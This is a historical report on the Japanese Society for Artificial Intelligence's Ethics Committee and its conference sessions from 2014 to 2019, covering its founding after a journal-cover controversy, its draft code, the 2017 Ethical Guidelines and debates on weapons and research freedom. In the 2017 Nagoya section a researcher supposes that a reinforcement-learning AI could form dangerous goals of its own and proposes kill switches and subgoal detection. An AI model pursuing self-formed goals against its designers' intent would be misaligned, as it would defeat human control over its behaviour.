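# AI ethics and safety sessions at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence annual conferences, 2014–2025

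## The society, its annual conference and the founding of the Ethics Committee in 2014

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is Japan's national learned society for AI research and holds the country's main annual AI conference. From 2015 onwards, the society's Ethics Committee used the conference to discuss AI's effects on society in front of AI researchers. The discussions covered jobs, regulation, a code of ethics, autonomous weapons, research freedom, copyright and generative AI. By 2025, researchers were also running their own sessions on the safety of large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) and on alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

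### The society and its conference

JSAI dates from 1986. At the end of March 2015 it had 3,201 individual members, 481 of them students, and 40 supporting companies, according to JSAI's *2015 年定時社員総会(第 30 回)* (2015), the papers for its general meeting that June. Individual membership shrank by about 2% a year after the 2008 financial crisis, then grew by 4% in the 2013 business year and by 10% in the 2014 business year. The society's unpaid directors came from universities and companies such as Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and IBM Japan.

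About a thousand people attended the annual conference in those years. JSAI2014, the 2014 conference, drew 1,005 people, of whom 411 were not members, more than a third were students, and some 618 gave presentations. When the committee describes a public discussion at the conference as a dialogue with society, the audience therefore consists largely of people who do AI research, many of them at the start of their careers.

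Three kinds of session are relevant to this report. A general session collects submitted papers under a standing heading, such as "AI and Society". In an organised session, named researchers pick a theme and gather papers on it. A proposed session is submitted as a complete plan, usually for a few talks and a panel. The Ethics Committee has used this last format. Its news page, JSAI's *お知らせ*, lists its 2019 event on research freedom as a proposed session, and JSAI used the same label for the committee's event in 2023. The type of session helps show who chose a subject. Papers in a general session reflect what individuals submitted, while an organised session shows that particular researchers cared enough about a theme to build a programme around it. A proposed session reflects a choice by the institution if it is held under the committee's name, so the organiser's name matters as well as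 the label.

JSAI listed no proposed sessions for its 2014 conference. It counted 294 papers in general sessions, 277 in organised sessions and 49 in "near-future challenge" sessions, plus two "special sessions".

### The dispute over the journal cover

In January 2014 JSAI changed the name of its bimonthly journal from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* and replaced its sober cover with an illustration. The editor-in-chief, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, and his deputy, Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications, gave their reasons in a preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal* (Matsuo and Kurihara, 2014). They reasoned that most people had no interest in a learned society but were curious about AI, and thought the field might have handled the AI boom of the 1980s badly. So they ran an open design competition, received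 about 100 entries in four weeks, and put them to a vote. The editorial committee and the general public both ranked the same design first, and the directors ranked it second.

The winning design showed a young woman with a broom in one hand, a book in the other and a thick cable plugged into her back. The editors explained that the concept was AI in everyday life, in the form of a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. They admitted they were somewhat nervous about whether the picture suited an academic journal and what past presidents and current members would think of it, but they did not mention gender.

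The controversy over the cover began in December 2013, before the issue's date. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023, in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*) cites the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who held that the image equated women with housework and implied that reading distracts them from it. Other critics, on social media, took the choice of cover as a sign of how few women the society and its leadership had, and of how little its members thought about such issues. The controversy soon drew attention outside Japan. A notice on a scholarly mailing list, *public controversy re cover of an AI journal*, referred to reports by the BBC, Agence France-Presse and the *Asahi Shimbun*.

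JSAI apologised on 9 January 2014. AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) reported that the statement was issued in the names of the chief editor and his deputy. They denied any intention to discriminate, but conceded that the design could be read as suggesting that women should clean, and regretted that a public academic body had not thought harder about it. They added that AI has no physical form and is hard to depict, that the appearance of future household robots is a difficult question, and that the society would keep exploring it.

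The society apologized more for carelessness than for the content of the picture. It kept its promise to continue the discussion, at least in print. In March 2014 its journal ran a special feature on the dispute that included work from outside the field. *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* (Ikeda and Yamasaki, 2014) examined the debate from the standpoint of visual representation studies. A year after the original cover, *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Osawa, 2015) introduced the next series of covers and summarized the arguments.

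### How the committee began

The society's board considered an ethics committee on 23 May 2014, a little over four months after the apology. According to JSAI's minutes, the board voted unanimously for the committee's "revival" (復活), a word that implies an earlier ethics committee had lapsed. The society and its officers have nonetheless always dated the present committee from 2014.

On 13 June 2014 Hitoshi Matsubara became president of the society and passed the chair of the Ethics Committee to Matsuo. Matsubara had held the title before him, but Matsuo was the first chair under whom the committee met. Matsuo, who had signed the apology for the cover, also handed the editorship of the journal to Kurihara that day.

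In late September the board noted that he was still choosing the committee's members. The committee first met on 15 December 2014 and again on 9 February 2015, according to JSAI's *倫理委員会の開催* (2016), a list of its meetings.

The first membership list, in the annual report for the year to March 2015, names seven people, including the chair. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University. The other two were the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase and Makoto Shiono of the consulting and investment firm Industrial Growth Platform. By 2016 the committee had nine members. JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは*, a short set of slides by Matsuo introducing the committee, adds two women, Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on science and society,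 and the science writer Katsue Nagakura.

Wright writes that official work on AI ethics in Japan began as "the direct result of a sexism debacle" at JSAI, rather than primarily from concern about how people were using AI or might use it later. According to him, Ema lobbied the society during the backlash until it agreed to set up an ethics committee. He cites a 2015 article by the committee's seven original members in the society's journal and a 2018 conference paper by Ema on the role of a researcher in her field. He adds that in 2014, the year the committee was founded, Ema and Hattori also set up a separate study group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility, in response to the cover.

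Matsuo does not mention the cover in his own accounts of the committee. In the 2016 slides he said its mission was to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society, share them with the public and discuss them. He warned that, in the AI boom, someone outside the field might at any moment issue a hasty set of "three laws of AI", even though there was no agreement on what "artificial intelligence" meant or how fast it would advance. He argued that researchers needed a voice of their own to keep the subject from becoming a tool of politics or marketing. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a 2016 article by Matsuo and Nishida, also placed the committee among the bodies then taking up AI's social effects, from Stanford University's AI100 project to OpenAI, and pointed out that JSAI had started early. In a statement as chair, Matsuo (2017) again began his account in 2014 with the relationship between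 AI and society. By then he had added learning from the public to the committee's mission.

Wright mostly explains what prompted the committee's founding, and Matsuo its purpose, but they disagree about motive. Wright plays down concern about AI's effects as a cause, while Matsuo gives no other. The board's minutes give no reason for the vote, so the evidence is either circumstantial or testimony from people who took part. The timing favours Wright, since a scandal, a public promise to think further, a special feature and a vote followed one another within five months, and the editor responsible for the cover became the committee's chair. Much of Wright's evidence also comes from committee members, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's reading. He makes at least one mistake, naming the novelist on the committee as Taiyo Fujii when both of the society's early lists have Hase, but this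 does not affect his argument about the committee's origin.

Matsuo's account better matches what the committee then did. The remit printed in JSAI's annual report was to discuss the relationship between AI and society. It did not mention gender or images, and Wright observes that the 2017 Ethical Guidelines never mention sexism. He criticizes the committee for turning a complaint about AI researchers' attitudes into a problem of explaining AI research to the public. That criticism has force, but the interest in explaining AI to the public predated the scandal and was the editors' stated reason for commissioning a new cover. The cover probably explains why the society acted in 2014, and the AI boom explains most of the committee's agenda.

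### Matsuyama 2014 and Hakodate 2015

JSAI2014 took place in Matsuyama from 12 to 15 May, a week before the board revived the committee, so the committee could not have held a session there. JSAI listed no sessions on ethics in its summary of the programme. The special lecture was about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, and the two special sessions covered creative collaboration between people and machines and the attempt to build an AI system that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Public events included a game of Go between a strong amateur and a computer, and an event tied to the film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist's mind lives on in a machine.

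However, JSAI did not give the titles of the 28 organised sessions in that summary, and any of them may have touched on AI and society. Judging by their titles, some of the papers that won prizes at Matsuyama touched on the subject in a technical way, including one on privacy in crowdsourcing and another on detecting abusive comments on message boards.

A year later, the committee had its own session at JSAI2015 in Hakodate. It held its third meeting there on the afternoon of 1 June 2015, the third day of the conference, as an open discussion lasting an hour and forty minutes. The only detailed account is the committee's own, JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), which describes a full lecture hall and many questions from the floor but does not record the questions. Matsuo organised the session. The panel consisted of the six other members, together with Kurihara and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Dwango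 Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who were by then the journal's editor and deputy editor. Matsubara took part as president. Many of those present had dealt with the cover or inherited the journal, but none of the three questions put to the panel concerned gender or the depiction of robots.

The panel first discussed whether AI would increase or reduce the number of occupations. Yamakawa expected fewer jobs that humans have to do. Shiono agreed if "work" means whatever counts towards GDP, but thought that volunteering and kitchen gardens would flourish. Hase predicted that there would be more occupations, that income gaps would widen among professionals who build a career over many years, and that careers would be harder to plan. Takeda said that labour had moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and that a new surplus would again produce new kinds of work. Nishida expected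 strong demand for people who excel at one thing, such as athletes, teachers or researchers, and a collapse in demand for university professors, who do several things tolerably well. The panel more or less agreed that work would not disappear, but that the mix of work would change and individuals would find it harder to keep their skills current.

They disagreed more about regulation. Matsubara and Takeda held that society should not or could not regulate AI. Yamakawa would accept some limits on its use, and Nishida wanted humans to make the final evaluation of people and the important decisions about human society. Hattori favoured rules wherever a risk was already visible. Kurihara supported regulation that seemed reasonable by present standards, but acknowledged that people themselves change. Hase thought rules could hold back a risky technology until society was ready for it. Shiono disputed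 the question, arguing that it was like asking whether to regulate telephones because criminals use them. He added that regulation cannot be separated from the intentions and power of the regulator, who might well keep using AI while forbidding it to others. His answer was the most political that day, and the account records no reply to it.

The last question was what mattered most for members of an ethics committee if AI was to develop. This wording treated the development of AI as the goal, and several respondents accepted that goal. Hattori wanted to show people, in dialogue with the humanities and the public, that AI was nothing to fear, and Hase wanted to make its impact easier to accept. Shiono raised the gap between people who can and cannot use AI. Nishida asked the society to write down AI's possibilities, merits and drawbacks in concrete terms so that everyone could share them.

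Takeda focused on the researchers themselves. Because he did not expect AI to design itself within the next twenty years or so, he reasoned that every system would have a human designer, whose ethics needed careful thought. He added that artefacts, unlike living things, have not undergone natural selection, and so may do harm in ways nobody has had the chance to eliminate. Within a year the committee had drafted a code of ethics for AI researchers.

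## The 2016 draft code, the 2017 Ethical Guidelines and their public discussion

On 6 June 2016, at JSAI2016 in Kitakyushu, the Ethics Committee held an open discussion of a code of ethics for AI researchers that it had drafted earlier that year. JSAI headed the text with a warning that it was a working draft for collecting opinions and not the society's official position. NHK and other media still covered it, and the *Nikkei* published a story the same day.

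### Why the committee wrote a code for people

In the slides that JSAI published after the session, Matsuo offered a researchers' code as one concrete response to his fear that people outside the field would hastily draw up "three laws of AI", and asked whether it was a good idea. JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), the detailed Japanese account of the next open discussion, records him giving a more modest reason a year later. He said the committee had repeatedly debated what the ethics of AI might be but could not even agree on what AI was, so it settled for the ethics of researchers as a base.

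*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, published in JSAI's journal that September, reported that the experts on the committee were mostly sceptical of risks from AI itself, since nobody then knew how to build a system that rewrites and improves itself. They found some accidental failures plausible, such as a designer giving a system the wrong objective, but they rated the people who use and build AI as the more realistic risk. Their examples ranged from military use to conversational systems that play on a user's feelings to sell things. The draft code was their first step in dealing with that risk. At the end of the article, they admitted that they had long wished for a simple "three laws of AI" to rival Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but there had turned out to be too many issues.

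### The ten draft articles

The committee reasoned in the preamble that AI is general-purpose and potentially autonomous, so it may affect people in areas its makers never considered and may do harm whether or not they intended it. The draft code was to apply to every AI researcher, including those outside JSAI, and required them to swear to observe it. It did not allow anyone to justify an act by citing a single article in isolation.

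Under Article 1, researchers were to contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights, respect cultural diversity and remove threats to human safety. Article 2 barred them from making false or unclear claims and required them to explain a system's limits and problems. Article 3 banned discrimination on grounds such as race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation and disability, and had researchers promise to do their best to give everyone equal use of AI. Article 4 required them to keep improving their own abilities. Under Article 5, they had to check the consequences of what they built and warn society of potential dangers. Article 6, headed "enlightenment of society" (社会の啓蒙), required them to teach the public what AI could and could not do and, where society had the wrong idea, to argue for what they believed was right.

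The last four articles were closer to law. Article 7 required researchers to obey regulations and respect intellectual property and contracts. Unusually, it also required researchers who judged that a law did not fit the technology to take responsibility for their actions and the consequences, which comes close to allowing conscientious disobedience. Article 8 prohibited researchers from harming others, using AI with intent to harm, or accessing other people's systems or data without permission, and required them to repair or limit any harm they caused by accident. Article 9, on privacy, applied to both researchers and "systems that contain AI". It prohibited using personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. Article 10 required researchers who discovered misuse to demand an explanation from the person responsible and, if the explanation was not good enough, to take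 steps to prevent the misuse. People who discovered or reported misuse were not to suffer for it.

### Tutiya's argument

Shun Tutiya of the National Institution for Academic Degrees and Quality Enhancement of Higher Education, a panellist at Kitakyushu, asked in slides published by JSAI why AI researchers "must not (yet)" talk about the ethics of AI. His reasons were that they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their results, and that they were only one part of a society that contains AI and so had no special standing to pronounce on it.

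Both reasons led him to conclude that the society needed a code first. With a code, researchers would define their responsibilities, show that they understood the ethics of ordinary citizens, and show that they were willing to explain specialist knowledge in terms others could understand. He compared this to the Hippocratic oath and said researchers needed to declare that they were not a cult. On this view, a code mainly serves to show that AI research is part of society.

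He then divided the draft's articles into duties of any citizen and duties of a professional. The four citizen duties were avoiding harm (Article 8), obeying the law (7), privacy (9) and fairness (3). The five professional duties were honesty (2), checking and warning (5), enlightenment (6), accountability (10) and self-improvement (4). He left Article 1 out of both groups. He thought the professional articles overlapped and needed reorganizing.

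He found that the draft lacked a "meta-article", a commitment to follow the code and to make others follow it. He also thought the draft could be reorganised around what is peculiar to AI, and mentioned "the machine question", the philosophical debate over whether machines can have moral duties or claims. Finally, he advised against declaring what one cannot do, and suggested leaving the specifics to separate guidelines for action.

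### From ten articles to nine

The committee collected comments in the hall, and on 30 June JSAI posted its replies with a report on the session. The committee then took comments online and from ethics specialists and the journal's editorial committee, and finished a new version in December 2016. The board approved the Ethical Guidelines in February 2017. Matsuo does not say which comments led to which changes.

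| Ethical Guidelines (2017) | Draft code (2016) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Contribution to humanity | Article 1 | Adds human dignity; members now "strive" to remove threats to safety |
| 2 Compliance with the law | Articles 7 and 8 | Drops the rider on ill-fitting laws, the ban on unauthorised access and the duty to repair harm |
| 3 Privacy | Article 9 | Drops AI systems and the consent rule; refers to the relevant law |
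| 4 Fairness | Article 3 | Drops the list of grounds for discrimination |
| 5 Safety | None | New article on safety, control, confidentiality and informing users |
| 6 Integrity | Article 2 | Adds AI's large effect on society |
| 7 Responsibility to society | Articles 5 and 10 | Keeps the duty to warn; drops the demand that misusers explain themselves |
| 8 Dialogue and self-improvement | Articles 4 and 6 | Replaces enlightening society with learning from it |
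| 9 Compliance by AI | None | New article on AI as a member of society |

The rewritten Article 8 is the clearest improvement. The draft portrayed researchers as knowledgeable and the public as prone to misunderstanding. In the final text, members acknowledge that society holds many views and commit to learning from them.

The change to the fairness article is harder to defend. Wright complains that the final guidelines never mention sexism, and this complaint is stronger because the June 2016 draft named sex as a ground on which researchers must not discriminate. The committee removed the word "sex" when it revised the draft, along with the other grounds.

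The wording also became softer. Takeda, one of the members, explained in 2017 that "should" had become "strive to" during the board's discussions, so that the guidelines would not read as obligations. In the Japanese text that JSAI approved, obeying the law, handling personal data properly and warning society of danger are still duties. But where the draft had all researchers swear to observe the code, the approved text has JSAI members only "keep in mind" to act with it as their guide. The official English translation, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is stricter. In it, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", and people who report misuse shall suffer no loss, whereas in the Japanese text members only strive to ensure this.

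The committee merged overlapping articles and promised less, which fits Tutiya's advice. But it did not adopt his meta-article, and it moved in the opposite direction by replacing the oath with "keep in mind". The only new clause about compliance with the guidelines applies to machines.

### Article 9

Article 9 requires an AI that is to become a member of society, or something equivalent, to be able to observe the guidelines as JSAI's members do. Matsuo called the article reflexive because researchers who follow the guidelines produce things that must also follow them. In 2017 he added that if such an AI built another AI, the second would have to comply too. He also said that no current system was advanced enough for the article to apply.

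The committee's official reasons for the article were partly cultural. Matsuo expected people who had grown up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, the robot heroes of Japanese comics, to find it easy to imagine AI as a member of society. He also cited the EU debate over legal personhood for robots. In 2016 the committee had itself discussed whether advanced self-driving cars might need a new legal status, "artificial person", alongside natural persons and companies. But Matsuo mainly wanted the article to make people ask what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines.

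If a JSAI member builds a scheduling assistant using a clinic's appointment records, Article 3 requires the member to respect the patients' privacy and handle their data according to the law. The requirement is brief, but the law supplies the detail, and the member clearly owes the duty to the patients.

Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's calendar and answers her messages, and her employer writes to ask why she is away on Thursday. The calendar shows a hospital visit. Under Article 9 of the guidelines, the assistant must be able to respect her privacy to count as a member of society, so presumably it should not disclose the visit. The committee offered no test for whether the assistant or its developer has complied if the assistant withholds the visit only because the developer installed a filter for medical words. The committee also left "quasi-member" undefined and did not say who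 grants that status, so it is unclear whether Article 9 applies to this assistant at all. If the assistant does disclose the visit, one can conclude at most that it has not qualified for membership, and Article 9 does not help decide whether the woman should blame the assistant, its developer or the company that runs it.

The 2016 draft dealt with this case better. Its privacy article applied directly to systems containing AI, whether or not they belonged to society, and its consent rule would have barred the assistant from passing on information that the woman had entered for scheduling. The committee replaced this modest rule for existing systems with a large question about future ones. Other articles are even harder to apply to AI. Article 8 requires members to constantly improve their own abilities, and an AI that did so would be close to the self-improving machine that the committee's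 experts had chosen not to worry about.

### The open discussion of 24 May 2017

The committee presented the guidelines at JSAI2017 in Nagoya, in a session open to the public. About half the audience did not belong to the society. Ema, who moderated with Nagakura, began by distinguishing three things that people call AI ethics. Research ethics covers researchers' social responsibility and misconduct, and applies to any science. AI ethics covers the principles for developing AI and its effects on society. Ethical AI means machines that behave morally, and trying to build them forces people to reconsider what rights and autonomy are. She borrowed the scheme from neuroethics, which distinguishes the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience of ethics.

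Ema then used it to compare documents from the previous six months, according to JSAI's English report. Apart from Article 9, the society's guidelines dealt with research ethics. Two other documents covered AI ethics more broadly: the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles that the non-profit Future of Life Institute had distilled from dozens of earlier documents, and "Ethically Aligned Design", a 138-page document on eight topics from the engineers' association IEEE. Both were addressed to lawyers and funders as well as engineers, and both touched on ethical AI, including artificial general intelligence. Ema argued that the further a document moves beyond research ethics, the more people from outside engineering have to help write it. One of the comments that the committee had collected online before the session likewise suggested that it bring in legal scholars and ethicists, as the IEEE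 had.

Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of the IEEE's initiative, was the guest on the panel. She praised the guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary, and for asking researchers to learn from the public. She then criticized Article 9. She asked how people who do not understand their own intelligence could build machines to meet human standards, how anyone could hold an AI responsible for decisions that came from data and algorithms people had made, and whether AI was to be an equal, a servant or a superior. She saw a double standard in expecting machines, which cannot yet bear responsibility, to answer for themselves as humans do. She argued that if the committee meant AI to be a member of society, it had to give AI duties and responsibilities, and she did not think it had worked that out.

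The committee members gave her different answers. Matsuo repeated that the article was there to provoke such questions. Nishida, who had pushed for it, had a practical motive. AI was starting to make decisions about people's lives and property, in driving and in financial trading, but law and custom had developed to govern dealings between humans. In Nishida's view, giving AI some social or legal standing would let society apply those existing rules to it. Hase treated the human standard as provisional and would rewrite the article if AI ever became more ethical than people. Hori said the committee had no view on whether AI was equal to humans, since that was for the world at large to decide. This range of answers is a success if the article was meant to start an argument, but it also supports Gal's complaint that the committee had not decided what the article meant.

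Gal later asked the engineers whether they should build something just because they could. Yamakawa's answer came closest in the session to what researchers now call AI alignment. Autonomy worried him more than generality, which he did not think made AI much more dangerous on its own. A subordinate who acts without waiting for orders is more useful than one who waits, but also riskier. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, means can become ends, much as a child comes to value money, so an AI could form new goals of its own even if humans had set the original one. He proposed kill switches at several levels, methods for detecting dangerous subgoals, and research on preventing such subgoals from forming at all. He said this last task leads back to Article 9 and the problem of giving AI something like human ethics. He thought halting AI development was almost impossible,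 so experts should work on reducing the risk. Kurihara countered that AI was, for now, a tool.

According to JSAI's English summary, one panellist hoped towards the end that AI as a partner might make people more ethical. Gal asked whether such a partner would get basic rights, such as freedom of expression. The panel replied that it would deserve them, and would in any case need to communicate to answer for its actions.

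### Guidelines without enforcement

The written comments that the committee collected before and during the session were more practical. People asked why the guidelines did not address dual use (research with both civilian and military applications) and whether the committee had confused present and future AI. One commenter, noting that the committee was said to have started with the journal cover, wanted it to clarify the status of freedom of expression. Another wanted more dialogue with the society's own members. Someone in the hall asked whether the guidelines would restrict members' research.

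Matsuo said they would not, because JSAI was a free place. In his February 2017 statement, he had said that the committee had no immediate plan to check papers or research projects against the guidelines, but would consider a practical procedure if most of the public and the members wanted one. The purpose of the guidelines was to give researchers and the public a starting point for dialogue by stating the obvious, that researchers work for society's benefit. He quoted Tutiya's remark that the public first needed to know that researchers were "not mad scientists". Nishida, however, distinguished institutional constraints from constraints in a researcher's own mind, and thought that guidelines with neither would be a little odd.

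The guidelines did reasonably well as an invitation to talk. They brought a mixed audience to Nagoya and drew serious criticism from abroad, much of which the committee published. JSAI was not unusual in having no sanctions. When Shiono asked Gal whether "Ethically Aligned Design" was binding, she said the short answer was no and the long answer was yes, because the IEEE also writes technical standards that can turn recommendations into requirements. JSAI had no similar way to make its guidelines binding.

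The defence is weakest for Article 7. A researcher who reports an employer's misuse of AI needs someone to turn to and some protection against reprisals, and dialogue provides neither. The revision weakened the promise, though the committee could have named a contact or a procedure without policing anyone's research.

Wright makes the broader charge that Japan's national effort between 2014 and 2023 was "ethics-washing", the use of ethical principles to put off regulation. In his view, the effort used progressive language but lacked the means to carry it out. JSAI was a forerunner of that effort. The communications ministry's advisory conference drew on the society's committee and shared several of its experts, but dropped the idea that AI itself should follow the principles. The ministry later included the society's guidelines in a comparison table with texts from the European Commission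 and the OECD, *AIガイドライン比較表*.

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* makes a narrower criticism of JSAI itself, that the committee assured members they did not have to change anything in their work. Matsuo's answers in Nagoya support this criticism. Wright's complaint that the committee saw only a problem of communication is less fair, because the committee had replaced "enlightening" the public with learning from the public. A learned society also has no power to regulate AI, and Wright does not show that JSAI wrote its guidelines to keep regulators away.

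## Autonomous weapons, research freedom and copyright: the sessions of 2018 to 2022

People in Nagoya had asked the Ethics Committee why its guidelines did not address dual use. A year later, the committee held its conference session on security technology. The session covered the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

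### Weapons and the UN talks at JSAI2018

The committee held the session in Kagoshima on the evening of 5 June 2018, with Beneficial AI Japan and the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative as co-hosts. The public could attend for free.

The committee explained its choice of subject in the announcement, JSAI's *【開催告知】2018年度人工知能学会全国大会 企画セッション「AIに関わる安全保障技術を巡る世界の潮流」（2018/6/5）* (2018). In March 2018 AI researchers including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton had declared they would stop cooperating with the South Korean institute KAIST over "killer robot" research. In April more than 3,000 Google employees had asked their chief executive to withdraw from a US Defense Department project. The committee also pointed to the UN talks, which had begun the year before, and noted that people were now citing JSAI's Ethical Guidelines as an example of self-regulation by experts. It thought technical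 experts also needed a chance to sort out the facts.

Heigo Sato, a professor at Takushoku University, was to speak for half an hour on international trends in security technology. He had worked at the Defense Agency's research institute and served on a trade ministry committee on export controls. Kentaro Minami, who handled the issue of autonomous weapons at the foreign ministry and had attended the UN's meetings of government experts, was to speak for the next half hour on the UN talks. The committee set aside twenty minutes for questions.

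The only known public records are this announcement and a short entry in JSAI's conference programme. They give the speakers' subjects but not their arguments, the audience's questions or any conclusion, so only the plan can be assessed. The committee planned a briefing by two specialists in what states do. Its two examples from that spring were of researchers and engineers refusing to do certain work, but no AI researcher had a slot to argue for or against refusing. A briefing made some sense, since few AI researchers would have known how arms talks work. But the question from Nagoya was about the society's own guidelines, which a briefing on diplomacy could only partly address.

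### What researchers submitted in 2018

On 7 June researchers presented papers in an organised session called "Artificial intelligence and ethics". Two of the papers came wholly or partly from industry, and both treated guidelines as a practical problem.

In *The comparison of AI Ethics Guidelines among Japan, the US and Europe* (2018), Uemura, Kozato and two colleagues at Toyota Central R&D Labs started from the position of an international company that has to follow many sets of guidelines at once. They suggested that the guidelines differ partly because of "national character", meaning that drafters in different countries or regions emphasise different things, and they compared the guidelines and discussed the differences with this in mind. The published abstract contains the hypothesis but not the findings.

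A rival explanation is that JSAI and the IEEE wrote for different readers, as Ema's comparison in Nagoya had shown. Their texts would probably differ even if both bodies were Japanese. Hiroshi Nakagawa's *AI 倫理指針の動向とパーソナル AI エージェント*, a survey of major guidelines published between 2017 and 2019, likewise used each document's intended readers to work out its drafters' aims. A fair test of national character would have to compare documents of the same kind, for example one government's guidelines with another's.

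The other industry paper, *Extraction of new guideline items from the view point of ELSI* (Fukuzumi, Jinno and colleagues, 2018), came from NEC and the University of Tokyo and was about health services. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues. Fukuzumi and colleagues thought that guidelines for AI development should reflect the views of the companies that provide a service and the people who use it. They wrote a use case for a sample digital health service, interviewed people about it and listed the concrete problems that came up. They drew twelve guideline items from these problems. Seven were new, and five were existing items for AI development that they had revised to fit services.

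The abstract does not list the items. The viewpoint matters because a developer might take transparency to mean documenting how a model was trained, while a patient may mostly want to know who will see her blood pressure readings.

The study covered only one field, and the items had not yet been tested for validity. Fukuzumi, Jinno and colleagues (2019) reported on that test at a conference on human–computer interaction in Orlando, in a paper with the same title, *Extraction of New Guideline Items from the View Point of ELSI*. According to the abstract, they gave questionnaires to 268 employees of IT companies and concluded that the new items were valid. This is useful evidence about how people in the industry see the items, but weaker evidence about patients, who were half the reason for the study. It also cannot show that a service built to these guidelines would treat anyone better.

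Judging by its title, a third paper, Fukuhara's *Challenges for AI which promotes humans' ethical behaviors* (2018), was about AI that encourages people to behave ethically. A panellist in Nagoya had hoped for something similar.

NEC and the University of Tokyo kept working together. At JSAI2022, Ishikawa, Ito and colleagues asked how well applied ethics can predict problems that no AI product has yet caused (*応用倫理の概念枠組みはAIが引き起こす未踏の問題をどこまで予測できるか?*, 2022). This is harder than drawing up guideline items, because a company launching a new kind of product has no record of past failures to consult. They tried two frameworks on several uses of AI: a theory of what makes discrimination wrong and an account of machines' moral agency as a kind of fiction.

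At the same conference, researchers from Fujitsu and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) ran an organised session on AI ethics and governance "between innovation and regulation". According to JSAI's programme, an NEC speaker discussed how to put AI ethics into practice through international standards, including the IEEE's.

### "Is there freedom in AI research?"

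On 4 June 2019, at JSAI2019 in Niigata, the committee devoted a session to research freedom, which a questioner in Nagoya had raised two years earlier. Takeda, by then the committee's chair, moderated. *【開催報告】2019年度人工知能学会全国大会企画セッション「AI研究に自由はあるか？」（2019/6/4)* (2019), the committee's account of the session, says that Japanese ministries had issued one set of AI guidelines after another, and that companies, engineering societies, the OECD and UNESCO were all debating the subject, so the committee wanted to discuss with researchers how they should respond.

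Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, gave the keynote. He presented a list of ethics documents from Japan and abroad and noted that recent ones covered fairness, accountability and transparency more than autonomous, general AI. By that measure, Article 9 of the society's guidelines, on AI as a member of society, already differed from the trend after two years. Nakagawa added that fairness and explanations depend on trust, and that one has to ask whether people are trusting an organisation, a person or the data. He expected AI to help people manage their personal data from before birth until death, so users would have to think about ethics too.

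Five speakers then related the question to their own work. Ema came closest to answering it. She described the forces that shape a technology as it develops, including government policy, resistance from users, the trade war at the time, and the preference in some fields for older, reliable technology. If she is right, AI research was never free of outside pressure, and ethical guidelines are one of many pressures, probably not the strongest.

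The others mostly spoke about relations between people and machines. Masahiko Osawa of Keio University, whose stated goal was to build Doraemon, wanted to turn artefacts from tools into companions. Masaki Suwa of Omron Sinic X, a corporate research company, thought companies needed to settle matters between the people around an AI system, such as who has the right to keep the data it generates, before asking about the system's own responsibility. Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology asked who is responsible if something goes wrong when a person and a robot act together, as in semi-automated surgery. Naoki Asakawa, a journalist at Nikkei BP and a member of the committee, said the debate had begun among researchers in 2014, spread to lawyers, ethicists and companies, and had now reached individual researchers and users.

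Takeda asked the panel how to balance technical solutions against changes to social institutions. Suwa gave the most concrete reply, using insurance as the example. Insurance works because nobody knows who will fall ill or have an accident, so everyone shares the cost. If AI removes much of that uncertainty, insurers can identify the people most likely to claim, and insurance may exclude the vulnerable. A more accurate model makes this worse, so the remedy has to come from changes to institutions. In *Which are Differential Treatment Morally Bad?*, presented at JSAI2021, Haruka Maeda (2021) asked when statistical discrimination in insurance is morally wrong.

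Ema went further, saying that companies knew fairness mattered but that they and society were structurally unfair. She said the debate on AI ethics should lead people to re-examine those structures. Osawa was more hopeful that research on human–machine interaction could advance technically and institutionally together.

Nakagawa brought up the trolley problem, the dilemma of whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. He said that in Japan, lawyers and ethicists tend to raise the problem and engineers then try to build AI that can solve it. He had heard that engineers in Germany see their job as designing a transport system in which the dilemma never arises. He concluded that technology alone could not settle such questions and people from many fields needed a place to work on them together. Asakawa wanted ordinary users to take part from the start.

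The session was more useful on responsibility and fairness than on freedom. In JSAI's account, nobody answers the title question with a yes or a no, defends a researcher's right to pursue a subject that others find dangerous, or names a subject that researchers should leave alone. Military research does not come up either, though it was the obvious case to discuss a year after the Kagoshima conference.

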